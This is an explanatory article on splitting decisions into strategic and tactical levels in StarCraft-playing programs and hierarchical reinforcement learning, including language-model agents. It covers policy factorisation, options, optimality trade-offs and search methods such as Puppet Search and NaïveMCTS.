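# Strategic and tactical levels of decision in complex games and in language-model agents

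## Strategy and tactics in real-time games

A real-time strategy game is a video game in which players act at the same time instead of taking turns. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's. Programs that play these games often divide their decisions between two levels. The strategic level makes slow, game-wide choices about how much to put into the economy, which technology and troops to buy, and where to send forces. The tactical level follows the strategic level's guidance and makes fast, local choices, such as which enemy to shoot and when to step back. Designers of language-model agents have adopted a similar division for long tasks in software, web and research work, where one component writes a plan and another carries it out. Much of the evidence on the division, though, comes from one game, StarCraft.

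### How StarCraft works

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft: Brood War in 1998 and a sequel, StarCraft II, in 2010. A player chooses one of three races. Terran armies are versatile, Protoss soldiers are strong and expensive, and the Zerg fight with large numbers of cheap, weak creatures. Each player starts with a few units and a central building. Workers collect minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research that unlocks better units, or soldiers. Minerals spent on a soldier in the second minute cannot be spent on a worker, which would have gathered enough to replace the minerals spent on it and later enough for several soldiers, but a player who buys only workers loses to the first attack.

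In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (2013), Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues listed how real-time strategy games differ from chess. Both players act at once. Actions take time to finish, and some may fail by chance. StarCraft advances 24 frames a second, so the position can change every 42 milliseconds, whether or not a player has finished thinking. Each player sees only the ground near their own units. The fog of war hides the rest, so players must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced a machine-learning environment for the sequel, describes the same fog and an action space that is "vast and diverse".

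Researchers describe these games in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The *state* is everything that is true of the game at one moment, including the position and health of every unit on both sides. The *observation* is the part of the state that a player can see. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin et al., 2018) defines it for StarCraft as the player's own units plus any enemy or neutral units within their sight range. An *action* is a command, or a set of commands for a program that can direct its whole army at once. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(action | situation). The situation has to include what the player remembers, because an enemy base is still there after the scout that found it dies and the player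 can no longer see it.

In principle, a player could assign a probability to every possible hidden state and update these probabilities with each new sighting. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they contain all the information an optimal policy needs, but that calculating them takes an impractical amount of computation.

The last term is *reward*, a number that measures how well the player is doing. The simplest choice in StarCraft is one point for a win and minus one for a loss, given at the end of the game. This makes learning hard because, as Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, a reward becomes a less reliable guide to an action as more steps come between them. A worker trained in the first minute may matter twenty minutes later.

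In game theory, a "strategy" is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that could arise, including every shot each soldier fires, so it is a policy in the sense just given. StarCraft players and the researchers who study them use the word to mean only a broad plan, such as attacking early or building up an economy first.

### Why nobody searches the raw game

Chess programs look ahead by trying moves and replies. Ontañón and colleagues estimated how many possibilities the same kind of search would face in StarCraft. Most units have 20 to 30 possible actions, but many of these need time to recharge, so the estimate assumes a conservative ten per unit per frame. A player controls 50 to 200 units, and a program can give them all orders in the same frame, so the choices multiply to between 10^50 and 10^200 joint actions per frame. A 25-minute game has about 36,000 frames. In chess,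 a player has about 35 possible moves at a time, and a game lasts about 80 moves.

Real-time games can also have far more possible positions than Go. Four hundred units on a map of 128 by 128 squares can be arranged in roughly 10^1685 ways, ignoring differences in their health. The usual estimate for Go is 10^170 positions.

These are rough estimates, and other assumptions give different numbers. Synnaeve and colleagues assumed 50 units with 25 distinguishable actions each and a 15-minute game, which gives 25^50 joint actions (about 10^70) and 21,600 steps. With either set of assumptions, no computer could list the options for a single frame, and looking two frames ahead would cover only a twelfth of a second.

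Top human players issue about 350 commands a minute, fewer than six a second, so at any moment they leave nearly all of their units alone. They manage because they think at a higher level than the individual unit. Robertson and Watson (2014), in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, explain how a program benefits from doing the same. Once an order to the group sets the aim, each unit can choose its own action. With fifty units and ten actions each, the program then compares 500 options instead of 10^50 joint choices. How much this helps depends on how far units with a common order can otherwise ignore each other. The designer must also make the group-level and unit-level decisions work together.

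### Three levels, or two

In their 2013 survey, Ontañón and colleagues divide decisions into three levels, which they treat as points on a continuous scale. The times below are their rough estimates of how long a change of behaviour takes at each level.

| Level | Time scale | Concerns | Typical matters | Place in a two-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 3 minutes | all of a player's units | build order, technology, army composition | strategic |
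| Tactics | 30 seconds | a group of units | army positions, surrounding an enemy, use of terrain | tactical, except for where whole armies go |
| Reactive control | 1 second | one unit | targeting, fleeing, hit-and-run | tactical |

Tactics involves planning a short way ahead, while reactive control involves no planning. Uncertainty grows toward the top of the table, because a soldier's target is visible but the best army to build depends on what the opponent intends and has hidden.

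Robertson and Watson merge the lower two rows into "tactical decision making", which covers short-term control of individual units and medium-term planning for groups. They call everything long-term strategic. This grouping is better justified by scope than by time scale. Both lower levels deal with a local fight, so they can work from a small part of the map and pursue a goal that a program can measure within seconds, such as removing as much enemy firepower as possible. Strategic choices can't be scored that quickly. Time scale alone would suggest grouping tactics with strategy, since tactics is only six times faster than strategy but thirty times slower than reactive control. With two levels, the policy becomes the probability of a strategic directive times the probability of an action given that directive.

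Players use their own terms, *macro* and *micro*, which do not quite match strategy and tactics. Micro is skill at controlling units in a fight, which keeps soldiers alive longer. Macro is skill at running the economy and keeping production going, which usually gives a player the larger army. Ontañón and colleagues found that the survey's middle level, tactics, falls partly under each. Macro also differs in kind from strategy, since a player can keep every factory busy and still produce the wrong army. Recent work separates macro from strategy. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a StarCraft II benchmark for language models, lists macro-management, unit control and strategic decision-making as separate demands. *STRATA* (2026), a design with several cooperating agents, assigns construction, production and repair to a logistics agent. Both this agent and the tactical agent take directives from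 a strategic agent.

### One early attack

The zealot is the basic Protoss soldier and fights hand to hand. In a zealot rush, the player builds two Gateways, the buildings that train zealots, and attacks with the first few before the opponent has defences. The decision to rush is strategic, and it uses up minerals that could have gone to workers or technology. At the tactical level, the player brings the zealots together, chooses a way in and perhaps surrounds the defenders to cut off their escape. At a lower level still, the player picks a target for each zealot and may do better to pull back a wounded one.

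*Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) describes how such orders are passed down in UAlbertaBot, a program modeled on a military chain of command. A module called the game commander collects all the program's information and picks a location to attack. It passes the location to a combat manager, which selects a squad and moves it there. When the squad comes within a set distance of the battle, a micro manager returns an action for each unit. Each module receives only the information it needs, so the designers could replace a hand-written script at one level with a search algorithm without changing the other levels.

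Information also has to travel upward, because what soldiers meet in a fight can be a reason to change the tactics, and new tactics can be a reason to rethink the strategy. Ontañón and colleagues describe a 2011 match in which this failed. Skynet, the winner of that year's main StarCraft competition for programs, faced Oriol Vinyals, a former professional player. Vinyals played Zerg and opened with an early second base, which helps the economy but leaves the base with little defense. Skynet happened to rush with zealots, the best possible reply. The attack broke through and nearly won the game in the first few minutes.

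Skynet then sent its next zealots in one at a time. Vinyals recovered and built mutalisks, flying units that zealots cannot hit. Skynet never produced enough air defence and lost its base. A tactical error had wasted a sound strategy, and Skynet did not change that strategy when the situation changed. The second game went wrong at the lowest level, when Skynet's soldiers shot at harmless medics while the enemy's tanks kept firing.

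A year later the Zerg player Bakuryu ran a handful of fast zerglings in circles around Skynet's base, and Skynet's zealots and half its workers chased them in vain. Each step of the chase was a reasonable reaction to an intruder, but nothing in the program accounted for the time Bakuryu was gaining to expand.

### Decisions that fall between the levels

Almost every account places resource management at the strategic level, but there is more disagreement about the deployment of forces. Ontañón and colleagues put army positions under tactics, and Synnaeve and colleagues define tactics as *where* to send units and strategy as *what kind* to produce. *TStarBots* (2018), a paper on programs for the full game of StarCraft II, describes a high-level module that groups squads into armies and gives each army an objective, such as attacking the enemy or defending a base. In *STRATA*, the strategic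 agent likewise chooses when to attack, and the tactical agent observes only its assigned units, nearby opponents, the base positions and its current objective.

The second arrangement makes more sense for a two-level agent. Whether an army should be at home or across the map depends on the state of both economies and on threats elsewhere, which an agent that sees only one battlefield cannot observe. But the local view is enough to decide how the army lines up once it arrives.

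Retreat is harder to assign to one level. A single soldier backing away from a blow is plainly reactive control. Withdrawing a whole army may be a tactical decision about the fight, or a strategic one about the game if the troops are needed at home. Ontañón and colleagues call the timing of attacks and retreats "tactical or strategic" without elaborating. In the 2011 version of UAlbertaBot, the game commander, at the top of the hierarchy, could call a squad back. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro worked on the same program and treated the choice as tactical in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (2015). Their program attacks if it predicts a win and otherwise retreats.

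Their prediction comes from a formula that dates back to the First World War. An army of A units with strength α beats an army of B units with strength β if αA^n > βB^n. The exponent n determines how much the number of units matters, and a value of about 1.56 fitted simulated StarCraft battles best. At that value, doubling the number of units helps as much as almost tripling the strength of each one. The formula also shows the effect of Skynet's mistake. If ten soldiers fight ten equal ones who arrive in two successive groups of five, the side that stayed together wins with nearly five survivors.

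Stanescu and colleagues replaced UAlbertaBot's slower battle simulations with this rule and played 200 games against each of six strong opponents. The average win rate rose from 60.8% to 63.9%, and to 69.7% once they had learned the unit strengths from earlier battles with each opponent. UAlbertaBot builds only zealots and always rushes, so its strategy did not change and the gain came from better judgement about when to fight. Much of the gain came against one opponent, MooseBot, where the win rate rose from 65.5% to 93%. Against the other five, the average rose from about 60% to 65%.

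Decisions about fighting suffer more from unreliable information than decisions about production do. Synnaeve and colleagues trained a neural network to guess which enemy units were hidden by the fog of war and fed its guesses to an existing program that won 61% of its games. When only the module that chooses what to build received guesses about the position five seconds ahead, the win rate rose to 66%. When only the module that positions armies and decides when to fight received them, the win rate stayed at 61%, and with guesses thirty seconds ahead it fell to 50%. The drop was partly due to that module's rules, which the researchers had not adjusted. Even when it received the true enemy positions, the win rate fell to 57%.

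But the researchers also saw a more general cause. Errors in what to build tend to even out, because the right units join the queue a little later. But an army that attacks when its estimate of the enemy is low and turns back when the estimate is high loses units both advancing and retreating, and gains nothing. The developers of the commercial strategy game *Kohan II* had seen the same wavering in their program's choice of goals. Robertson and Watson report that the developers adjusted a goal's priority once the program had chosen it, so that the program would not drop the goal at the next small change.

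## Writing one decision as a strategic choice and a tactical choice

An agent in situation s picks a directive z, such as "rush", and an action a, such as ordering a zealot forward. Its policy gives every such pair a probability, π(z, a | s). By definition, the probability of the action given the directive is π(z, a | s) divided by the probability of the directive. Multiplying both sides by the probability of the directive gives the chain rule:

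π(z, a | s) = π_S(z | s) · π_T(a | s, z)

Here π_S is the strategic level's policy and π_T is the tactical level's. If an agent decides to rush half the time, and attacks with probability 0.9 when rushing, it rushes and attacks with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The opponent sees only the attack, which could also have happened under another directive. The attack's overall probability is therefore a sum over all directives z: π(a | s) = Σ_z π_S(z | s) · π_T(a | s, z).

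The chain rule holds for any two random quantities, so every agent satisfies this formula, whether or not it has strategic and tactical levels. If an agent has no strategy and z is just the result of a coin tossed each time it acts, the product is still correct. The product can also be written in the other order, as π(a | s) · π(z | s, a), which would suit an agent that acts first and thinks of a plan afterwards.

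The formula describes a real design only after designers restrict its two factors. They usually limit z to a small set of values, keep it fixed for many steps, and give each level only part of the state.

### What makes it a hierarchy

If a directive could specify an order for every unit in every frame, the strategic level would make all the decisions and the tactical level would only carry them out. A small set of directives prevents this. In *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots whose upper level picks one of a fixed number of skills. The lower level receives only the skill's number as information about the plan. Language-model agents usually write their directives as text, so the set of possible directives is much larger, but a phrase like "heat the object" still leaves the agent to work out how to reach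 the appliance, open it, put the object in and switch it on.

A short directive also leaves out things that the lower level could have used. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, note that agents with two levels consistently do worse than single-level agents on tasks that need quick, precise movement. They trace part of the gap to upper levels that can propose any state as a goal, including states the lower level cannot reach. The distance of the goal also matters. In their simulation of a point following a path, nearby goals kept the point close to the curves but made it jitter, because a small error in placing a close target greatly changes the direction to it. With distant goals, the point moved smoothly but cut the corners. Similar problems could arise in StarCraft, where controlling units in a fight also requires speed and precision.

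Keeping a directive in force reduces the number of strategic decisions. In a 25-minute game of StarCraft, an agent that reconsiders its strategy every three minutes makes nine strategic decisions, counting the one at the start. With five directives to choose from, there are about two million possible sequences of directives for the whole game, compared with at least 10^50 joint actions in a single frame. A computer can easily list two million sequences, although it still has to estimate how each would turn out.

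An agent designed to use subgoals may still not keep them. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if every subgoal ends after one turn, the agent's actions have the same probabilities as those of some agent without subgoals. They found a milder version of this in HiPER, a language-model agent from the paper of the same name by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026). By the end of training on text-based household tasks, HiPER was replacing a one-turn-old subgoal on 55% of turns. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added a small training penalty for dropping a subgoal after one turn or keeping it past eight. The rate fell to 7%, subgoals lasted four turns on average, and the success rate rose from 83% to 91%.

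These are averages over three training runs of a very small model (0.6 billion parameters). Peng and colleagues, who used models of 1.5 and 7 billion, had reported that HiPER switched often early in training and then learned to hold its subgoals. So persistence may depend on the model and the training settings as well as the design. Persistence seems to matter for performance in other domains too. When Li and colleagues let the upper level of their robots choose a new skill at every step, the robots performed poorly.

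If each level uses only some of the information in s, the formula becomes π_S(z | f(s)) · π_T(a | g(s), z), where f(s) is what the strategic level uses and g(s) is what the tactical level uses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) gives the example of a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four stops and wants to go to one of the four. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (one of the stops or inside the taxi) and the destination, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. But the part of the program that drives to a chosen stop needs only the taxi's square and that stop, which makes 25 × 4 = 100 combinations. It can ignore whether the passenger is in the taxi, so the same routine works for fetching and delivering.

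The upper level can ignore details too. In *Hierarchical Decompositions of Stochastic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Guan, Afshari and colleagues (2022) studied a chase between two players on a grid with walls. Each player can be in 68 places, which gives 4,624 joint positions, and the usual method solves a small optimisation problem for each position in every round of calculation. Guan and colleagues divided the grid into four rooms. The upper level uses only the room each player is in, which gives 16 combinations, and the exact squares matter only once the two players meet in a room. They solved these local chases first and used their values as rewards in the game between rooms, so the upper level can evaluate entering the opponent's room without using exact squares. In simulations this took far less computation, and the resulting players still did reasonably well against opponents that used the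 exact solution.

The upper level sometimes needs details that a strict division would leave to the lower level. *Integrating High Level and Low Level Planning* (Trautman, 2016) describes a robot with several routes to its goal and a crowd in the way. A conventional planner picks the best route on the map and leaves the local planner to follow it, even if another route would now be easier. Trautman's planner scores the route and the local path together. Suppose the corridor scores 0.6 on the map and the detour 0.4, but the crowd reduces the chance of a good local path to 0.2 in the corridor, compared with 0.9 on the detour. Multiplying gives 0.12 for the corridor and 0.36 for the detour, so the planner chooses the detour. The chain rule applies to both planners, but Trautman's also uses information about the crowd to choose the route.

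### From one decision to a whole game

Let the strategic level choose directives z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on at steps b_0, b_1, b_2 and so on, with b_0 = 0. Each directive stays in force until the next one replaces it. The probability of a whole game is then

P(game) = p(s_0) · ∏_k [ π_S(z_k | s at step b_k) · ∏_t π_T(a_t | s_t, z_k) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ]

The outer product has one term for each strategic decision. The inner product runs over the tactical steps from b_k through the step before b_{k+1}. The last factor is the probability of the next state, which accounts for the rules of the game, chance and the opponent's actions. Li and colleagues use a product of this kind in which every directive lasts the same number of steps.

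If the agent itself decides when to change its directive, each step needs one more factor for the choice between keeping and switching, as in HiPER. When HiPER's agent keeps its subgoal, it copies the previous one, so that step has no factor for choosing a new subgoal.

The strategic choice depends on the state at step b_k, so information gained at the tactical level between two strategic decisions can affect the strategy only at the next one. A longer commitment interval means fewer strategic decisions, but new information can take longer to affect the strategy.

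### Rush or expand

A small example shows what persistence does. An agent chooses "rush" or "expand" with equal probability. At each step it attacks with probability 0.9 if it is rushing and 0.1 if it is expanding. Averaged over both choices, it attacks half the time.

If the agent holds its directive for four steps, the probability of four attacks in a row is 0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 = 0.328. A flat policy without memory that also attacks half the time attacks four times in a row with probability 0.5^4 = 0.0625, less than a fifth as much.

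| Agent | Four attacks in four steps | Exactly two attacks in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Directive held for four steps | 0.328 | 0.049 |
| New directive at every step | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| Flat policy without memory | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| Flat policy that remembers its own actions | 0.328 | 0.049 |

The agent that redraws its directive at every step has two levels and the same probabilities as the agent that keeps its directive, but it behaves exactly like the flat policy without memory. More than a third of the time, it attacks on two steps and holds back on the other two, which carries out neither plan well. The agent that keeps its directive does this about one time in twenty.

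A flat policy can produce the same pattern if its choices depend on its earlier actions. After one attack, the odds are nine to one that an agent with a directive is rushing, so the probability that it attacks again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two attacks the probability is 0.89, and after three it is 0.90. A flat policy that attacks with these probabilities makes four attacks in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90, which is again 0.328. It also needs matching rules for every other sequence of actions, and it has to reset at step five, when the other agent draws a new directive.

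Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, make the same point in general terms. An arm that is picking up an object and an arm that is putting one down may pass through the same position and need opposite movements there, so the position alone does not determine the next action. The agent needs some record of what it is doing. A directive is a compact record, but memory of past actions can also serve, and in a real game the position of an army already halfway across the map partly shows what the agent is doing. A flat policy with enough memory can therefore produce any behaviour that two levels can, and a flat policy can be optimal, but having two levels can change how easily an agent finds good behaviour.

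### How the learning signal divides

One common way to train a policy is to adjust its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so that games with a high reward become more likely. After each game the learning program computes ∇ log P(game), the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the log-probability of that game fastest. It multiplies this by the game's total reward and averages over many games. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the whole-game formula comes apart into one sum for each level:

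∇ log P(game) = Σ_k ∇ log π_S(z_k | s at step b_k) + Σ_t ∇ log π_T(a_t | s_t, z in force at t)

The factors for the rules and the opponent disappear because they do not depend on the agent's parameters. In the 25-minute game above, the strategic sum has nine terms and the tactical sum has 36,000, one for each frame. When the agent decides for itself when to switch, those decisions add another sum.

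This separation needs a record of the directives. Li and colleagues work only with the actions, since those are all the environment receives. The probability of four attacks is then the sum over both directives given above, and the logarithm of a sum cannot be split into separate terms. They proved that the two-sum formula is still a good approximation if the skills are different enough, and that the error shrinks as each skill runs for longer. In the example, "expand" accounts for 10% of the probability of a single attack but only 0.015% of the probability of four in a row, so ignoring it makes almost no difference. An agent can also avoid the problem by logging its own directives and treating them as part of the game, in which case Peng and colleagues proved that the gradient separates exactly.

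Both sums still depend on the result of the same game. If a well-timed rush fails because the zealots arrive one at a time, the loss counts against the decision to rush as well as against the way the zealots marched. HiPER tries to make the credit more precise by comparing each decision with a suitable average:

- For a new subgoal, it compares the reward that followed with the reward the agent usually gets when it picks a new subgoal in that state.
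- For an action, it compares the reward with what the agent usually gets in that state under the current subgoal.
- For a switch, it compares the expected reward from choosing a new subgoal with the expected reward from carrying on with the old one.

Better comparisons reduce the noise, but a strategy's score still depends on the tactics used to carry it out. An agent that handles zealots badly will learn, correctly, that rushing doesn't work for it. If its tactics later improve, the best strategy may change, and the strategic level would then have to learn again.

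### Splitting a single command

Programs for StarCraft II often split individual commands as well. A command has a type, such as "attack", a unit or group that carries it out, and a target. The chain rule applies here too:

π(a | s) = π(type | s) · π(unit | s, type) · π(target | s, type, unit)

With 10 types, 50 units and 1,000 targets, there are 500,000 possible commands. A network that chooses the parts in turn scores only 10 + 50 + 1,000 = 1,060 alternatives. Choosing each command then takes much less computation, but the number of commands in the game stays the same. The choice of "attack" also applies to only one command, whereas a directive shapes many commands in succession. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, uses both methods. It splits its commands into parts and also conditions them on a summary of a human player's strategy.

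The two kinds of split can look alike in a program's output. At every turn, the language model in HiPER writes "keep" or "switch", then a subgoal, then an action, and each field depends on those before it. The fields of a StarCraft command depend on each other in the same way. But when HiPER keeps a subgoal, that subgoal carries over from the previous turn and still guides the agent's actions. If HiPER switched every turn, the subgoal would be just another part of the current action.

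### Options and the semi-Markov value equation

Sutton and colleagues introduced *options*, which became a standard way to describe choices that last more than one step. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule β(s) that gives the probability of stopping when the agent reaches state s. One of their examples is opening a door. The agent may start this option when a door is in front of it, the policy reaches for the knob and turns it, and the option stops when the door is open.

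A zealot rush could take the same form. The agent may start it once it has a Gateway. The policy trains zealots and sends them to attack, and the option stops when the enemy base falls or the attackers die. At each step the agent takes an action, observes the new state, and stops or continues according to β. When the option stops, the upper level picks another. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the upper level can choose long plans and single actions in the same way.

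Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a *Markov decision process*, in which every action takes one step and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Sutton and colleagues showed that adding a fixed set of options, and running each until it stops, gives a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which choices can take different amounts of time. The best value that the agent can get from state s is then

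V(s) = max_z E[ r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k · V(s′) ]

In this equation, z is the option the agent chooses, k is the number of steps the option runs, r_1 to r_k are the rewards along the way, and s′ is the state in which it stops. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over random outcomes, including how long the option takes. The equation for single actions is the same with k = 1. With γ = 0.99, a position worth 1 counts for 0.99 if the agent reaches it in one step and for 0.37 if it reaches it in a hundred. A slow option therefore has to lead to a much better position than a fast one to be worth choosing.

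The equation also speeds up planning. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, using a method that works backward from the goal one choice at a time. After two rounds of planning with single moves, the method had found accurate values only for squares within two moves of the goal. When it used options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its hallways, it found the best route from every square in the same number of rounds.

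That test suited the options because the goal was in a hallway. When the researchers put the goal in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options could not plan a way to it, so they had to add the single moves back. Planning then began slowly, sped up once it reached the first hallway, and came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

### What restriction can cost

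Even when an agent can reach the goal using its options, the route may be longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues tested an agent that crosses an open area in small steps, using seven options that each take it straight to a landmark. The best route that completes every option takes 600 steps, while the best route with free movement takes 425. If the agent checks at every step whether another option has become more valuable, and switches when one has, it cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that this rule never makes the expected result worse, as long as the agent's values for the options are correct.

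Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. The 600-step route is hierarchically optimal despite being 175 steps too long, because it is the best possible for an agent that must walk to one landmark after another. Dietterich also defines a weaker standard, *recursive optimality*, in which each part of the policy does its own task as well as it can, given how the parts below it behave. A recursively optimal policy can earn even less reward, because the best way to do one part may leave the next part in a bad position.

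In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. It loses one point per move. The wall between the rooms has an upper and a lower door, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The designer creates one task for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal. The first task ends at either door, with the same reward for both.

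Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. The quickest way to finish the first task is through the lower door, but the whole trip then takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. The trip through the upper door takes 4 + 2 = 6 moves. Both parts of the eight-move trip are optimal for their own tasks, so the policy is recursively optimal. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy also allows the six-move trip.

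The designer can fix this by giving the doors rewards of −2 and −6, the total reward for the rest of the trip from each door. The robot then chooses correctly, but the designer has to know the value of each door before the robot has learned the second task. Guan and colleagues could pass values up from local chases to the game between rooms because they solved the chases first. Here, values must pass down from the whole task to one of its parts. Dietterich describes earlier methods that estimate such values by solving the problem repeatedly, and notes that they are not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

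A StarCraft program faces the same difficulty if its tactical level earns a reward only for winning fights. An army may win a fight by chasing the enemy across the map and then be too far away to defend its own base. The designer could add a penalty for ending a fight that far away, but the right size depends on the state of the whole game, which the tactical level was supposed to be able to ignore.

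Dietterich settles for recursive optimality despite this because the program can then learn each part once and use it anywhere. If the taxi's best way of driving to a stop depended on what it would do afterwards, the driving routine's state would have to include the passenger and the destination, and the reduction from 500 states to 100 would be lost.

Poorly chosen tasks can also keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than a longer route. In the two-room example, suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the task in the right room end at either the goal or a door, by analogy with the task in the left room. Unless the robot is already near the goal, the quickest way to finish the task is to go back out through a door. The robot then moves back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a task with each crossing.

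## Searching separately for a strategy and for combat moves

Before a program can choose between directives, it has to estimate where each one leads. Search programs simulate each choice by trying it on a copy of the current position, running the copy forward and scoring the result. Time is short, so designers have to decide what to simulate. A program that compares a few complete plans can follow each one for minutes of game time, but it leaves the fighting to fixed rules. If it instead compares orders for individual units, it fights well but searches only a short way ahead, so it plans badly. In 2017 Nicolas Barriga, Marius Stanescu and Michael Buro built an agent that divides its time between the two kinds of search.

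They tested it in microRTS, a small real-time strategy game for research. It is played on a square grid with one resource, two kinds of building and four kinds of unit (workers and light, heavy and ranged soldiers). The standard setting has no fog of war and no randomness. Programs usually get 100 milliseconds per frame and can look ahead with the game's own simulator, which StarCraft does not offer.

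### Choosing among scripts

A script is code that takes a game state and returns orders. Moraes and Lelis (2017), in *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games*, describe how a set of scripts can shrink a search by limiting each unit to the moves that some script in the set would give it. They call this restriction an *action abstraction*. It leaves each unit with at most as many options as there are scripts. With unlimited time, an agent that considers every legal move would do at least as well, but in a real game it can try only a tiny fraction of them.

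Fifty units with four scripts each still have 4^50 possible combinations, about 10^30. *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft* (Churchill and Buro, 2013) introduced a method for battles that avoids testing them all. It first gives every unit the same script. Then it goes through the units one at a time, tries each script in simulation, and keeps any change that improves the result. One pass takes 50 × 4 = 200 trials.

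*Puppet Search* (Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, 2015) reduced the options further by choosing for a player's whole side at once. Its scripts can play a complete game but leave a few decisions, called *choice points*, to the search. One example is which soldiers to build. If each player has one choice point with four options, the search has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations to simulate at each step, and 4,096 over three steps.

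The first version played StarCraft with four scripts, each a rush with different Protoss soldiers. About every 2,000 frames, it paused the game for six seconds to plan, which in the middle of a game was long enough to look 6,000 frames ahead, or a little over four minutes of play. The researchers turned off the fog of war. They built the simulator by combining existing models of the economy and of combat with a rough model of how squads move.

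Against six strong programs, this version won 51.8% of its games. The zealot rush alone won 49.7%, so chance could explain the difference. An agent that picked one of the four scripts at random would have won 35.5%, and one that knew the best script for each opponent would have won 61.8%. Puppet Search won more than half its games against four of the six programs, compared with three for the zealot rush. But it won only 3% of its games against Ximp, while one of its own scripts won 28%.

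### Sampling orders for individual units

*Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Ontañón, 2017) describes a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* that uses no scripts. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead of listing them all. In each trial, called a *playout*, the program picks moves that have done well so far, plays on for a while with quickly chosen, often random moves, and scores the final position. It then adds this score to the averages for the moves it picked.

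The usual method breaks down when there are far more joint orders (one action for every unit) than playouts, because most of them never get a trial. Ontañón's program, NaïveMCTS, therefore also keeps a separate average for every action of every unit. It assumes that the score of a joint order is roughly the sum of one score per unit. In the version that he used in tournaments, each playout starts in one of two ways:

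- With probability 0.4, the program puts together a joint order from the separate averages. For each unit it usually takes the action with the best average, but a third of the time it picks at random.
- Otherwise, it repeats the complete joint order that has the best average so far.

The assumption fails, for example, when two soldiers can kill an enemy only by attacking together, because neither attack is worth much alone. Repeating complete joint orders partly corrects for this, since their averages include the effect of the combination.

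The method still needs many playouts. Ontañón found that NaïveMCTS did poorly with only 500 playouts per frame, probably because the separate averages were not yet reliable. On maps of 12 by 12 squares, his program took 615 milliseconds for 1,000 playouts, so about 160 would fit into 100 milliseconds.

Its playouts are also short, lasting 100 frames each in the experiments of Barriga and his co-authors. A worker needs 10 frames to move one square and 200 to build a barracks, the building that trains soldiers, so a playout that begins when the worker starts building ends with the barracks half finished. On a large map, a playout also ends long before a distant army reaches the enemy. The scores therefore contain little information about whether building the barracks or sending the army was a good idea.

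### How the size of the map matters

*Game Tree Search Based on Non-Deterministic Action Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, 2017) compared these methods on maps of increasing size. The largest were copies of maps from a StarCraft competition. The table gives the average win rate in percent for some of the fifteen agents.

| Agent | 8×8 | 16×16 | 24×24 | 64×64 | Competition maps |
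|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaïveMCTS | 53.7 | 57.4 | 33.9 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Task network, three rushes | 54.6 | 53.0 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Task network, flexible | 73.1 | 47.8 | 20.5 | 36.9 | 12.0 |
| Puppet Search, choice of soldier | 68.5 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Puppet Search, soldier and second base | 22.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

Eight of the fifteen agents were versions of Puppet Search, so each agent's average depends heavily on how it did against that one method. But NaïveMCTS did so much worse on the large maps that the choice of opponents can't explain it. Puppet Search was weak on the smallest map, where careful control of units matters most. A simple script that attacks with workers won 76.5% of its games there, more than any version of Puppet Search.

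The two task networks come from *Adversarial Hierarchical-Task Network Planning for Complex Real-Time Games* (Ontañón and Buro, 2015). A hierarchical task network breaks a large task, such as winning the game, into smaller ones until only single commands remain. There can be several ways to break up a task, and the adversarial version searches through both players' choices as a chess program searches through moves and replies. The flexible network has separate tasks for harvesting, training and attacking. The other has a single choice at the top, between three rushes, so with two players its search compares nine outcomes and then stops.

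Barriga and colleagues think this explains why Puppet Search did so much better than the three-rush network, which had very similar options. After Puppet Search has simulated one pair of choices, it considers the same choices again from the new position, so it can plan to change scripts later. This led to strategies that none of the scripts contained. The agent often began by attacking with workers, then trained stronger soldiers and sent the surviving workers to gather resources.

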